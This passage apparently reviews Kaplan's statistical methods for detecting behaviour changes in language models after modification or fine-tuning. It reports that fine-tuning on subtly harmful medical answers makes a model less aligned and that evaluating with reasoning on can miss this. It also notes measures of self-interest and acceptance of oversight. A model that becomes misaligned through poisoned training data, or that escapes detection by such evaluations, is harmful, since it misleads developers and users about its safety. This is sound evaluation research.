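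The difference between the two unmodified samples was −0.05 points, with a 95% interval of −0.18 to 0.08. A second null test used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and the full model accepts or replaces each token. Under the strict acceptance rule, the output has the same distribution as the full model's apart from rounding errors, so any larger difference indicates a software fault. This test exposed two such faults during development. In the final run, the difference was 0.05 points for a Qwen model, with an interval that included zero. For a Llama model, it was −0.14 points, with an interval of −0.27 to −0.01, which narrowly excluded zero.

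As positive controls, Kaplan used two versions of the model that skip some layers. Earlier tests had found losses of 0.59 and 1.05 points. The new study detected both losses in the right order, but they were about twice as large as predicted, partly because the new prompts included harder problems. Kaplan also decided in advance to count a version as equivalent to the original only if its 90% interval lay within 0.3 points of zero, which is a stricter standard than finding no significant difference.

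The October 2026 study applied the approach to changes in a model's behaviour after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower dataset. Kaplan compared two samples from each of 40 model configurations. The 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons on questions about self-interest, the number expected by chance. It excluded zero in 1 comparison on accepting human oversight and in none on harmful requests.

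For positive controls, Kaplan fine-tuned models on 6,000 medical answers and varied the share that were subtly harmful. With reasoning off, Qwen became steadily less aligned as that share rose, by about 5 percentage points at 25% and 43 points at 100%. With reasoning on, it showed no detectable change up to 75%. The positive controls therefore showed that testing with reasoning on can miss the effect of harmful training data, which the null tests had not shown.

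The choice of baseline also affects the study's conclusion. Fine-tuning on correct medical advice alone lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points. Kaplan therefore compared the harmful versions with a model fine-tuned on correct advice, to separate the effect of the harmful content from that of fine-tuning itself. A developer deciding whether to release the fine-tuned model would still need to compare it with the original, because users would experience the combined effect.

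Kaplan argues that the judge's biases cancel out if they are the same before and after the change, and that the null test shows this. But the null test compares outputs from the same model, so it can't show that the judge treats two different models alike. Kaplan also compared the judge's labels with reviewers' on 72 replies to harmful requests, and they agreed on 71. One error in 72 is consistent with an error rate of about 6%. That error rate is tolerable for models that comply with 13% to 38% of harmful requests, as Kaplan's did, but it is far too high for measuring a harm rate of 1 in 10,000.

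The instrument is also too coarse to measure rare harms. With 35 harmful requests, it could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 percentage points. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from 0.9% would take about 4,000 independent replies from each model. By the same formula, distinguishing 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000 would take about 235,000.
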